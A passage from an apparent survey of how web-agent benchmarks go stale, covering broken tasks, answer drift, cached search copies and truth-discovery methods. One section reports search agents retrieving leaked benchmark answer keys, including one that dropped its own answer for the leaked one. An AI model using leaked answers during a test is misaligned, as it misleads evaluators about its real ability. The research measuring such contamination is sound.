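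The 17 passes on WebVoyager are odd because those tasks were supposed to be impossible, blocked or outdated. The judge may have been wrong, or the agent may have found the information on another website, which WebVoyager allows. Some of the tasks may also have been possible, so an exclusion list can contain errors, just like a list of gold answers.

Whether a site blocks an agent also depends on the test setup. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a custom browser identifier was triggering Cambridge Dictionary's defences, so they kept the site's 43 WebVoyager tasks and ran them separately without the identifier. They removed 55 other WebVoyager tasks that they considered outdated and impossible to repair by changing the dates, which left 588.

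Liu and colleagues' results table places scores on 588 tasks beside other teams' scores on 595 tasks, on tasks from 12 websites, and on task lists of unreported size. They include the known task counts and warn that test methods differ. Readers can see that the scores are not directly comparable, but they can't adjust for the differences using the averages alone.

Akkil and colleagues recommend removing impossible tasks from the official benchmark and recalculating all earlier scores. The recalculation requires every team to publish a pass or fail for each task. Anyone could then compare two agents on the tasks both attempted, even if the teams used different task lists. This would remove the effect of teams privately excluding tasks, but it wouldn't correct for different graders or test dates.

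### Auditing replicas

A replica's pages don't change by themselves, so it doesn't need the regular maintenance that a live benchmark does, but mistakes in its tasks and answers remain until someone corrects them. WebArena Verified is an audited version of the WebArena replicas, and *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as manual. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the auditors reviewed the tasks and reference answers and put the data under version control. They also supplied deterministic scoring programs, which always give the same verdict on the same run.

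Teams have also repaired WebArena privately. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes how the developers of the agent of that name corrected some tasks before testing it, fixing problems that ranged from typing errors to logical inconsistencies that affected the results. They also made the scoring stricter for the 176 tasks in which an answer only had to contain certain words, and more lenient for the 45 that required an exact match. Comparing Surfer 2 with an agent tested on the original WebArena would therefore combine the effects of better tasks, different scoring and a different agent.

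Even after an official correction, researchers may test on different tasks. The *Web$hell* team tested agents on 789 of the 812 tasks in WebArena Verified, while Chow and colleagues used 581 that they considered valid. Scores on those two sets could differ because of the tasks as well as the agents.

Automatic scoring can still be wrong when agents are tested on replica websites. WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 WebArena tasks chosen to make repeated tests cheaper. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026) reports a human review of all 165. The reviewers broke tasks into smaller goals and checked progress after each action. They found a consistent gap between the performance the benchmark measured and what they observed.

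Builders who edit a replica can also make their own records of it stale. Pham-Dinh and colleagues built MiniWeb, a benchmark with 65 invented websites and 369 tasks, and recorded a person completing each task. When they later tested their scoring programs on the recordings, they had to leave out 67 recordings because they had since changed the site, data or task. The current programs rejected another 119, sometimes because the recording had missed a step or the team had edited the task. That left 183 usable recordings, about half of the total.

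The benchmark's builders controlled every page, which prevented outside changes, but they still made mistakes in the tasks. A person also went through 120 agent runs and found eight tasks that had a faulty check or required an unnecessary step. In one, the checking program passed an agent that joined a meeting without the passcode. The builders fixed those eight tasks and removed seven others in a final review.

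### How maintainers find and repair faults

Pan and colleagues maintain Mind2Web-Live by replaying recorded tasks on a schedule. They save each action, the position of the button or text box in the page's code, its coordinates on the screen, and any text entered. A program repeats the actions on the live website and reports steps or scoring checks that no longer work. A person then reviews the task.

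Over three months, the team dealt with 18 faults by deleting seven expired tasks and recording new routes for the other 11. Replay helped people find the faults, but each repair still took about half as much human work as the original annotation.

A test can still work when its recording breaks. Pan and colleagues score agents on "key nodes", the steps that every valid route must include. For a list of upcoming adventure films, these are opening the right page, choosing the adventure genre and sorting by popularity. An agent can choose the genre before or after sorting. If the website moves the genre button, the recording may fail while the scoring still works.

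Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, add a second check for such cases. Their benchmark has 2,524 requests that an agent can understand only from a user's browsing history, such as finding a book in the user's favourite genre. Several recordings with the same preference but different targets, such as different mystery novels, support each request. Before each round of testing, the maintainers carry out the following steps:

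1. A program replays the recordings. If at least three reach the page where they originally ended, the request stays.
2. If fewer than three succeed, a language model gets the full request, including the correct target, and checks whether the task is still possible by another route.
3. If the model can't complete it, the team tries to replace the target, for example with a new product that fits the same preference.
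4. If no suitable target exists, the team excludes the request.

The first step takes little compute because it doesn't use a language model, but it can miss a problem with a single target. Suppose a request refers to a novel the user viewed on May 25, and the library removes that novel's page. If three recordings about other novels still work, the request passes the check anyway.

The second step can favour some agents. Tasks that the checking model can't complete may get a new target or be removed, while the rest stay unchanged. Yang and colleagues name Qwen3.6-27B as a possible checker and also test agents that use it. The remaining tasks may therefore suit this model better than they suit others. Having people review a sample of the failed checks would show how often the model rejects tasks that are still possible.

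Xue and colleagues replace faulty tasks in Online-Mind2Web and publish a dated log on the dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web*:

| Date | Tasks updated |
|---|---|
| April 5, 2025 | 6 |
| November 3, 2025 | 36 |
| November 23, 2025 | 2 |
| December 11, 2025 | 5 |
| December 14, 2025 | 2 |
| January 2, 2026 | 1 |

The log contains 52 updates to 49 different tasks, about 16% of the benchmark. Three of the six tasks updated in April needed another update in November. The maintainers try to keep each replacement about as long as the original and on the same website, so a site that broke or blocked the first task may also break or block the replacement.

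These dates show when maintainers made repairs, not when the tasks failed. The large November update followed user reports and included websites that had added CAPTCHAs. A fault that nobody reports can stay in the benchmark for months. Xue and colleagues released their paper in the same month as the April updates, so some of those updates may have corrected early mistakes rather than responded to website changes.

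Replacing tasks keeps the total at 300, but it can change scores. Suppose all 36 tasks replaced on November 3 had been impossible, and an agent can solve 60% of the new ones. Its score would rise by 7.2 points even though the agent hadn't changed. The maintainers added a date to the IDs of those 36 tasks, so a researcher can tell which version an agent attempted. They also plan to revise simple tasks when agents' scores approach the maximum. That would make the benchmark harder, so scores could later drop even if the agents hadn't become worse.

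Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, try to prevent most of these problems when they write the tasks. Their benchmark, KNOWS, has 110 tasks in which agents research a subject and produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Gill and colleagues prefer facts that don't change and appear on several websites. They still found 20 tasks whose gold data came from particular websites, and listed the 23 web addresses involved.

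The benchmark's maintainers have promised to check those addresses by hand at regular intervals, but have not said how often. They will also develop automatic checks, but will rely on them only after the results consistently match those of the manual checks. If a change to a website makes a task much easier, much harder or impossible, they will update the task or replace it with a similar one. Each update or replacement creates a new version of the benchmark, and the old version stays in an archive.

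The archive preserves the requests and scoring programs, but the live websites continue to change. It can therefore only partly meet Gill and colleagues' expectation that old results will stay reproducible. A researcher in 2028 could see exactly what an agent had to do in 2026, but might be unable to run the same test, which would also require a saved copy of the pages.

### When the page still loads but the answer has changed

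Replaying a recorded browsing session detects broken routes more reliably than changed facts. For example, a recorded session might open a museum's website, click "Plan your visit" and reach the page with the opening hours. If the closing time on that page changes from 18:00 to 17:30 in October, every click still works and the address is the same, so the replay succeeds even though the gold answer is now wrong.

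Pan and colleagues' scoring checks would probably miss this change too. The team prefers to identify key nodes by web address, because the address stays the same when a page's layout changes. The museum's new hours appear at the old address, so the check would still pass. To find the change, the maintainer has to compare the stored answer with the current page.

| Fault | Replaying the steps | Comparing the stored answer with the page |
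|---|---|---|
| The page has disappeared | Finds it | Finds it |
| A button has moved, but the task still works | May report a fault | Finds no change in the answer |
| The page shows a new closing time | Misses it | Finds it |
| The builder misread the page at the start | Misses it | Finds it if the reader checks the right field |
| The official page is wrong | Misses it | Misses it |
| The site blocks agents but not the checking program | Misses it | Misses it |

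*Web$hell* made this kind of comparison for WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that agents answer by following links from a given page. It removed questions whose reference pages were inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the gold answer, which left 420 questions. A replay that tested only whether the pages opened would have kept the questions whose evidence was gone.

The check has to read the closing time for the right day, not just search the page for the old answer. If the museum now closes at 17:30 on Thursdays but still closes at 18:00 on Saturdays, a program that searches for "18:00" would accept the stale Thursday answer. A search for "17:15" would also accept the builder's original misreading, because the page lists that time as the last admission.

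People can check a small benchmark by hand. At five minutes each, Gill and colleagues' 23 addresses would take about two hours, and Yang and colleagues' 2,524 requests would take about 210 hours. Yang and colleagues' tasks depend less on changing values, though, because the agent only has to reach the right page. For a large benchmark of prices or opening hours, a program could save the relevant part of each page during the replay and send a person only the parts that changed.

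*Online-Mind2Web* uses an LLM judge to decide from screenshots whether the agent succeeded, rather than stored gold answers, which could go stale. The judge agrees with people about 85% of the time. The maintainers still have to notice when no product meets a limit in the request any more, such as a maximum price.

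## Repeated measurements of how fast answers go out of date

An audit compares a benchmark at its release with the same benchmark on one later date. Researchers can use it to count how many Mind2Web tasks had expired by then, but not to tell when they expired or whether an answer changed and then changed back. To find that out, they have to check the same question against a live source repeatedly.

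Wang and colleagues published LiveSearch, a benchmark of financial questions, in October 2026. The wording of each question stays the same, and a program looks up the gold answer again every day.

### Storing a program instead of an answer

A LiveSearch question has three parts: the text, a program that fetches the gold answer, and a matching rule. The program sends a request to a professional financial data service and picks one value from the response. For example, it might take the closing price from the latest row of a price table and round it to two decimals. The instructions for picking a value can't contain branches or free-form expressions, so the same response always produces the same gold answer.

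The matching rule determines how close an agent's answer must be to the gold answer. The strictest rule compares the two numbers at the gold answer's precision, and a looser one also allows a small relative error. A third rule, for answers in words, accepts any answer with the same meaning. An answer with the wrong sign fails under every rule, so a rise of 0.01 never matches a fall of 0.01.

An automatic check rejects any question that contains a fixed date. Questions use relative times instead, such as "the most recent trading day", and the daily job puts the actual dates into the program's request. So a question can't expire the way WebVoyager's request for a Bali hotel in January 2024 did.

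Each daily run produces a dated snapshot that nobody edits afterwards. It contains the gold answer, the unrounded value, the period the value belongs to and the exact request. Anyone who publishes a score has to name the snapshot it was based on. If the service has no data for a question that day, that day's test leaves the question out instead of reusing an old answer.

In *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (2026), Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues at Adobe use a similar method to evaluate agents that analyse company data. They store each gold answer as a Python function and run it while the agent is working, so both use the data as it stands at that moment. They measured how closely an LLM judge's verdicts agreed with those of three human experts on 53 requests, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.43 when the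 judge had the computed answers, 0.33 when it had reference answers written in prose, and −0.38 when it had no reference.

Their result is better evidence about judging than about how fast answers go out of date. The team used a synthetic database, and the agent had to identify a prediction goal and find suitable datasets. The gold functions returned the names of the right datasets, which are less likely to change from day to day than prices are.

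A builder could write a program that loads the museum's official page every morning and reads Thursday's closing time. The program would detect the October change to 17:30 within a day, but a person would still have to check the reading and choose the source.

The choice of source matters in LiveSearch too. Some agents took the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds from a website that collects figures from elsewhere. They answered 1.247% and were marked wrong because the official value was 1.2439%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the data service becomes an error in the gold answers. Outsiders can inspect the snapshots but can't freely rerun the programs, because the service is proprietary.

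### One stock question over three days

One question was about the daily price change of Hong Kong stock 01022, in Hong Kong dollars and adjusted for events such as share splits.

| | September 14, 2026 | September 15 | September 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the data service | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gold answer after rounding | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Does September 14's answer pass? | Yes | No | Yes |

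An agent that memorised Monday's answer would have failed on Tuesday, because the price had risen instead of falling, and would have passed again on Wednesday. A maintainer who checked only on Monday and Wednesday would have seen no change in the gold answer.

Wang and colleagues followed 109 questions over these three days. The gold answer changed at least once for 76 of them (70%), and 56 had a different answer every day. To measure how long a copied answer stays useful, the team submitted the previous day's gold answers as if an agent had given them. Of the 109 answers, 66 failed on Tuesday, September 15, and 68 failed on Wednesday, September 16. When the team submitted Monday's answers on Wednesday, 71 failed. Four of Monday's answers, including the one for stock 01022, had failed on Tuesday but were correct again on Wednesday.

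The 70% reflects the choice of questions as much as the speed of financial markets. The team chose from questions whose answers it expected to change daily, and had already removed data fields that never change. Answers changed for 71 of the 81 questions about daily trading records and company valuations, but for only five of the other 28. Interest rates and similar economic figures barely changed. A pool with more questions about interest rates and fewer about shares would have had a much lower figure.

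Rounding also affects the count. The opening price of another stock fell from 0.039 to 0.038 Hong Kong dollars, but the gold answer was 0.04 on all three days. A benchmark that publishes more decimals will record more changes from the same source.

### What "latest" refers to

"Latest" can refer to three different dates, which Wang and colleagues call clocks:

- The **benchmark date** is the day of the test.
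- The **request cutoff** is the last day for which the program asks for data.
- The **observed period** is the day or period to which the returned value belongs.

On Monday, September 14, the request cutoff for US shares was Friday, September 11, the last trading session with settled prices. An agent that reported a price from Monday's unfinished session would not have answered the question asked.

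The period an answer describes can lag further behind. On both September 15 and 16, the gold answer for the trading volume of Hong Kong stock 08033 was 50,000 shares. On the 16th, the program requested data up to that day, but the service returned the figure for September 15. Public web pages may list the 16th with a volume of zero, and agents sometimes reported such empty days as the latest session. A question about a Chinese deposit rate had an even older answer of 1.30%, dating from January 15.

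The three dates help a maintainer work out why an answer hasn't changed. Over the three days, 33 of the 109 gold answers stayed the same. For 17, the service had supplied data for a new period and the answer happened to be identical. For the other 16, it had supplied no data for a new period. Without the observed period, a maintainer couldn't tell either case from a program that had stopped updating.

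Museum websites rarely give the dates when their opening hours apply. If a page has listed a closing time of 18:00 since March, the museum may have kept the same hours or forgotten to update the page. A program that reads the page every day gives the benchmark builder a recent date for the reading, but the period when the hours apply is still unknown unless the page has a date such as "valid from 1 March".

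### How the same score can hide different results

Wang and colleagues also compared three models' results on September 14 and 16, using the 85 questions that all three had attempted on both days. They scored each answer against that day's gold answer.

| Model | Correct on September 14 | Correct on September 16 | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 |
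| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 |

DeepSeek's accuracy was identical on both days even though 22 of its 85 verdicts had changed, so a maintainer who tracked only the average would have missed the changes.

The results don't fit the explanation that changes in the gold answers were to blame. DeepSeek gained a net six correct answers on the 56 questions with a different gold answer on September 16, and lost six on the 29 questions with the same gold answer on both dates. Across the three models, 14 answers to those 29 questions changed from right to wrong, and none changed from wrong to right.

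If these changes were random, some should have gone the other way, so something other than chance may have made the 29 questions harder by September 16. The web tools may have been at fault, since the page-reading tool had been down the day before, or agents may have mistaken an empty trading day for the latest session. Each model attempted each question only once per day, which is too little data to determine the cause. Several runs per day would show how much a model's verdicts vary when neither the question nor the answer has changed.

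### Tool servers that respond with something different

LiveSearch covers one data service, while *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, July 2026) measured drift across more than a hundred. Agents in this benchmark use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to databases, web services and other software. An agent first completes a task on the live servers while a program records every call and response. The benchmark's tasks come from these recordings.

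To see how well the recordings had aged, the researchers reran 246 of them, taking up to three from each server. No language model was involved. A program repeated each call, compared the new response with the recorded one and put the result into one of several categories. Of the 938 calls that completed:

- 33% returned an identical result.
- 67% succeeded but returned something different.
- 0.4% were broken, because the tool's interface had changed or the data it needed had disappeared.

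Another 320 calls failed for reasons the program couldn't identify, which may have included network faults. The researchers left these out of the percentages. If all of them had been permanent breakages, the broken share would have been at most 26%.

An uptime check, which tests only whether a server responds without an error, would miss nearly all of this change. It would catch the four or so broken calls but miss the roughly 628 that returned a different result, so it would find about one problem in 160. It might also flag the 320 unexplained failures, many of which could be temporary.

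The results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Completed calls | Identical | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% | 64% |
| Industry and business | 41 | 29% | 71% |
| Maps and weather | 30 | 27% | 60% |
| Reference works | 48 | 27% | 73% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% | 75% |
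| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% |

The other 13% of the map and weather calls, about four calls, were broken, and they account for all the confirmed breakage in the study. Law makes up 46% of the sample, largely because one publisher runs separate servers for many countries. Without law, the identical share rises from 33% to about 38%.

The two studies compared different things, so finance could be steadier than science even though LiveSearch's answers changed quickly. A recorded call may ask for a share price on a past date, which no longer changes. A search for scientific articles can return a different list as soon as someone publishes a new one.

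For the same reason, the 67% overstates how many gold answers had gone stale. The program compared whole responses, and a new article at the top of a list changes the response even if the fact the task needs is still there. The figure also includes all changes since each recording, so it isn't a weekly or monthly rate.

Kamiński and colleagues decided to score agents on the recorded responses because scores from the live servers would depend on the date of the test and the subjects of the tasks. The drawback, as with Mind2Web's saved pages, is that an agent fails if it takes a valid route outside the recording.

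In an earlier trial, the team lost nine of ten Wikipedia recordings because its own simultaneous requests exceeded the site's limit. In the main study, only one process at a time contacted each server. A maintainer who rechecks hundreds of pages on one booking site could trigger a similar block and easily mistake it for expired tasks.

### AI search services that use old copies

An agent may read an old copy of a source even if the source itself is up to date. Many agents use a search service to fetch pages instead of opening them in their own browser. From September to November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to developers (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026).

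The researchers set up their own web pages, each containing a code that nobody could guess. They asked a service about a page, replaced the code, and asked again later. OpenAI's service began returning the new codes after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's still returned the old ones after a day or more. All three also used a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question.

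In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service answered with the old code even though the server logs showed that it had fetched the new version of the page. Chen and colleagues suspect that the service answers from a stored copy and uses the new download only to update that copy for the next question. A benchmark builder who checks the website's log could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had seen the current page.

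The researchers then used eight public sources, each with a number that only goes up, such as the count of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain. They asked each service for all eight numbers every 45 minutes for about three days. They also kept their own log, so an old number showed exactly how far behind the answer was. On most of the sources, Google's typical answer was almost current, OpenAI's was about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. For one source, Anthropic's service mostly used a copy more than ten days old.

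Ordinary web pages were much harder to test. For each of 90 frequently changing homepages, the researchers asked a service to quote a passage from the page at its usual address. At the same time, they made the same request with a random tag added to the address, which forced the service to fetch the page again. They counted an answer as stale if the forced fetch matched the current page and the ordinary answer did not. They called the reverse case a control miss. An old copy can't cause a control miss, so the rate of these misses shows how often answers go wrong for other reasons.

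| Service | Stale answers | Control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 3 |
| xAI | 12 | 4 |
| Google | 17 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 9 |

Only Anthropic's service had clearly more stale answers than control misses. For the other three services, Chen and colleagues couldn't tell an old answer from a wrong one, because a model may quote the wrong lines, paraphrase them or fail to read the page. Anthropic's service was also the only one to report when it had fetched each page. By those times, 65% of the copies it used were more than an hour old and 7% were more than a week old. Staleness could therefore be measured in few services because of what the companies disclose, and the other services may use old copies of ordinary pages just as often.

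A day's delay seldom matters for a museum's opening hours, but half an hour can be too long when the question is whether a booking slot is still available. A benchmark that compares the agent's answer with the live page will then mark an agent wrong even though it correctly reported what its search service supplied. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services also don't read text that a page adds with JavaScript, so a booking calendar that loads this way would be missing from the agent's copy.

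Shared copies can also affect comparisons between agents. If a builder tests two agents half an hour apart, the second may get the page that the service fetched for the first. To diagnose this later, the builder needs to save the text each agent received as well as the addresses it visited. The services can also change during a study, as Anthropic's did in October when it began to follow one of the instructions that websites use to forbid stored copies.

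### Answers that never change can leak

A benchmark that asks only about facts that don't change, such as the year a museum opened, avoids drift, but its answers can spread across the web once it is public. An agent may then find the answer key while searching. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* and measured it for three agents from the search company Perplexity.

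The researchers searched the agents' logs for copies of the test questions on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the 2,500 difficult expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a leaked copy, and gave the leaked answer.

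Han and colleagues repeated the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, to rule out the possibility that agents had done well on them because they were easier. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That would change the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by at most half a percentage point, which matters only when comparing closely ranked agents, though answers can also appear on other sites. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when the researchers restricted searches to pages published before each benchmark. Some of that fall could be due to losing useful newer pages unrelated to the benchmark.

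Agents seem to find leaked answers more often for older benchmarks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent from Alibaba on six sets of medical questions. The agent found both question and answer for nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, which dates from 2022, but for only about 1% of the newer MedXpertQA. When it had seen a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Age isn't the only difference between the two sets. MedMCQA's questions come from medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation websites also publish them.

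An agent that finds a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported 11 cases in which agents found leaked answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. When the company blocked the leaks and reran the questions, the agents still got eight of the 11 right. Counting all 11 as failures would therefore have slightly understated the agents' ability.

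Answers that change quickly protect a benchmark against leaks. A leaked list of LiveSearch answers would be wrong for about 60% of the questions the next day. A museum's closing time offers less protection because it changes less often. It may stay the same for months, long enough to leak, and then change, which makes the gold answer wrong.

Builders have tried to keep benchmarks up to date either by updating the answers to existing questions or by writing new questions. *OKBench* (2025) describes two early examples, FreshQA and RealTime QA. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) generates questions automatically from recent changes in Wikidata, a public database of facts. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) replaces questions that most leading models can answer without searching. It does this only once a year because new questions are expensive to generate and suitable new facts are scarce.

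| Benchmark | What changes | How often | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Answers to about 600 fixed questions | Regularly | People |
| RealTime QA | About 30 questions from news quizzes | Weekly | A program that collects the quizzes |
| *LiveSearchBench* | Questions about recently changed facts | With each new copy of the database | A program |
| *EvoBrowseComp* | Questions that models can answer from memory | Yearly | Language models |
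| LiveSearch | Answers to fixed questions | Daily | A stored program for each question |

New questions give leaked answers less time to spread, but they can change scores even if the agents stay the same, as can the replacement tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Fixed questions with updated answers avoid that problem, and they are the only kind in the table that can show how long a particular answer lasts.

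### Opening hours and shop prices

None of these measurements covers museum hours or ticket prices, which change on a different schedule from share prices and search results. LiveSearch's measurements also covered only three days in September, so they missed changes of season and Christmas closures, when museums are most likely to change their hours. That period is too short to extend its daily rate to a whole year. Studies of two other subjects offer some guidance.

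The first is the price of using AI models, which may differ between companies running the same openly available model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) first checked these prices at long intervals over several weeks, and they looked fairly stable. A program then checked them every 15 minutes for a day. It found no price changes for a model with eight providers, two changes for a model with 15 providers, and 14 changes for a model with 30 providers. The cheapest provider of that last model changed three times that day.

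A question about the cheapest offer can therefore go stale more often than a question about one seller's price, because any competitor can change the answer. The same may be true of airline tickets and hotel rooms, although there is no reason to expect their prices to change at the same rate as those of AI providers. The comparison between the two measurements is useful beyond AI providers because it shows that a builder who checks a price once a week can't tell a stable price from one that changes and then changes back between checks.

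Answers also go out of date when a place closes. Mattingly, Sahu and Anderson (2025), in *Community Pharmacy Turnover and Context of Openings and Closings by Ownership Type*, followed more than 60,000 American pharmacies over 14 years. Openings and closures together came to about 6.2% a year, and independent pharmacies opened and closed more often than chains. If half of that turnover were closures, about 3% of pharmacies would close each year. A task that depended on six such places would then have about a 17% chance of losing at least one within a year, assuming that one closure doesn't make another more or less likely. Opening hours probably change more often, since a shop can change them many times before it closes for good.

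A benchmark builder could measure how fast answers go out of date by recording the opening hours and prices of 200 venues every week for a year. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for assessing data collected from websites, notes that online prices may depend on the time of day. It also notes that failed visits leave gaps, especially in academic projects without full-time staff to repair the collection program. The builder should therefore visit each page at the same time of day and record a failed visit as missing, not as "no change".

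The weekly program would collect about 10,400 pages in a year, but a person would need to read only those with a changed value. Half of the venues could be chain shops and half independent, to test whether the difference between chain and independent pharmacies also applies to opening hours. The builder would also need to phone a sample of the venues whose pages never changed, in case some of those pages were out of date.

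## Theory of weighing sources and scheduling rechecks

Even with a year of weekly records for 200 venues, a benchmark builder would have to decide which value to store for each fact when sources disagree, and how soon to check it again. Database researchers have studied the first problem under the name "truth discovery". Research on search engines addresses the second, because search engines have to keep their saved copies of web pages up to date. Both lines of research offer short formulas, but the builder often has to guess the inputs.

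### Counting votes

Majority voting stores the value that more sources list than any other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proves that this value is the most likely to be true if sources work independently, are equally accurate, spread their errors evenly over n possible wrong values, and have error rates below n/(n + 1). With ten possible wrong values, that limit is about 91%. Voting can work with such poor sources because all correct sources list the same value, while the errors are divided among many.

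Sources are rarely equally accurate, so the paper also derives a weight for each vote. A source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and any particular wrong value with probability (1 − A)/n. The ratio of the two is nA/(1 − A), and its logarithm is the weight of the source's vote:

weight = ln(nA/(1 − A))

The builder chooses the value with the highest total weight. To get each value's probability, the builder multiplies the ratios of the sources that list it, then divides by the sum of these products over all possible values. The product for a value that no source lists is 1.

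In the museum example, suppose the official page has an accuracy of 0.9 and lists a closing time of 18:00, while two blogs, each with an accuracy of 0.6, list 17:00. If there are ten possible wrong times, the official page's ratio is 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, and each blog's is 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15.

| | Independent blogs | One blog copied the other |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 (official page) | 90 | 90 |
| 17:00 (blogs) | 15 × 15 = 225 | 15 |
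| Nine times that no source lists | 9 | 9 |
| Probability of 18:00 | 28% | 79% |
| Probability of 17:00 | 69% | 13% |

Two mediocre blogs therefore outvote a good official page if they are independent, and lose if one copied the other.

The result also depends on n, which is hard to choose for opening hours. Independent bloggers who make random typing errors would seldom both write 17:00, so their agreement is strong evidence that it is correct. But if 17:00 was the museum's old closing time, it may be the only wrong value anyone is likely to publish. With n = 1, the ratios are 9 for the official page and 1.5 for each blog, and 18:00 has a probability of 80% even if the blogs are independent. The two times tie at n = 4. Dong and colleagues recognise that out-of-date values are more common than other errors, and offer an extension that doesn't assume errors are evenly spread.

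### Estimating accuracy and truth together

A builder seldom knows that a blog is 60% accurate, because measuring its accuracy requires the true values, which the builder can't find without knowing how accurate the sources are. *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web* (2007), by Yin, Han and Yu, addresses this circular problem with TruthFinder, a method that alternates between scoring the sources and scoring the values.

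TruthFinder computes the probability that at least one of the sources listing a value is right, and ignores the sources that list something else. In the museum example, this gives 90% for 18:00 and 1 − 0.4², or 84%, for 17:00, although the museum can't close at both times. Yin and colleagues reduced such overconfidence with a fixed damping factor. Dong and colleagues instead make the values compete, as in the table above, and add a test for copying. Their program works in a loop:

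1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. Estimate how likely each pair of sources is to share copied data.
3. Add up the weighted votes for each value, with less weight for likely copies.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its values are true.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracies settle.

In the paper's small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about everyone, while two others copied a poor source and added errors. Majority voting gets three employers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of them, and weighting sources by their estimated accuracy corrects the third in the fourth round. By round 11, the estimated accuracy of the best source has risen from 0.52 to 0.97. The estimate for the copied source has fallen from 0.53 to 0.40, which matches its two correct answers out of five.

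A larger test used 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops. The researchers checked the chosen author lists against the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Books with correct authors |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Accuracy weights only | 79% |
| Copy discount only | 83% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Accuracy weights and copy discount | 87% |
| The same, with credit for similar values | 89% |

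In simulations with many copiers, methods that weighted sources by estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple majority vote. A widely copied source agrees with its copies, so it looks accurate and gains weight, which makes its errors harder to correct.

The bookshop test had an average of 19 listings per book, far more data than most benchmark builders will have. A small museum might appear on three sites. With only two sites that list the same facts and start with the same accuracy, the loop can't determine which is more accurate, because each disagreement counts equally against both. A third site helps, but with only a few facts, a site's estimated accuracy depends heavily on chance. A blog with an accuracy of 0.6 has about an 8% chance of getting all five facts right (0.6⁵) and looking perfect. Dong and colleagues also found less accurate and less stable results in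 simulations with fewer facts.

A benchmark builder could phone a sample of venues to measure each site's accuracy directly. The sample should cover each kind of fact separately. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that voting does worse on facts with several true values, so these need separate treatment too. For example, a museum that closes for lunch has two closing times on the same day, and a method that picks only one would mark the other correct answer wrong.

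The loop also assumes that a source's errors on different facts are independent, which fails if a blogger copied a whole page of old hours. It assumes that copying between one pair of sources doesn't depend on copying between another pair, and that sources don't copy from each other in a circle. Dong and colleagues broke several of these assumptions in simulations and saw little loss of accuracy. But they limited the method to facts that rarely change, such as a book's authors, and to data from a single date. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (2009), their companion paper, addresses changing facts.

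### Recognising copies

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose a builder thinks there is a 20% chance that one of two blogs copies from the other. Suppose also that each blog gets 20% of facts wrong, a copier copies 80% of its values, and each fact has ten possible wrong values. One shared correct value raises the chance of copying only to 23%, while one shared wrong value raises it to 91%, because independent sources would rarely make the same mistake.

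A builder who is unsure whether a source depends on one already counted can multiply its vote by 1 − cp, where p is the probability that it does and c is the share of values that a copier copies. In the museum example, with c = 0.8, the official 18:00 outweighs the two blogs once p exceeds about 42%.

Stale values can make this test falsely indicate copying. Two bloggers who visited the museum three years ago may both have correctly written 17:00, but the program would now treat this as a shared mistake and therefore as evidence of copying. This error helps with the closing time, because it reduces the weight of the old value. But the program would also discount the blogs' agreement on facts that haven't changed, such as where the entrance is.

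Deliberate or accidental noise can hide copying. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, a group that copied one value perfectly could not get a false value accepted as true, even with 1,000 members. A group of four could when the original source was right about everything else and its copiers replaced a fifth of their other values with random ones.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. This is a minimum, because the sample left out most of the collection, including many of the originals. Their text-matching program recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A test that compares values, like Dong and colleagues', could still detect that reworded pages share the same wrong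 price.

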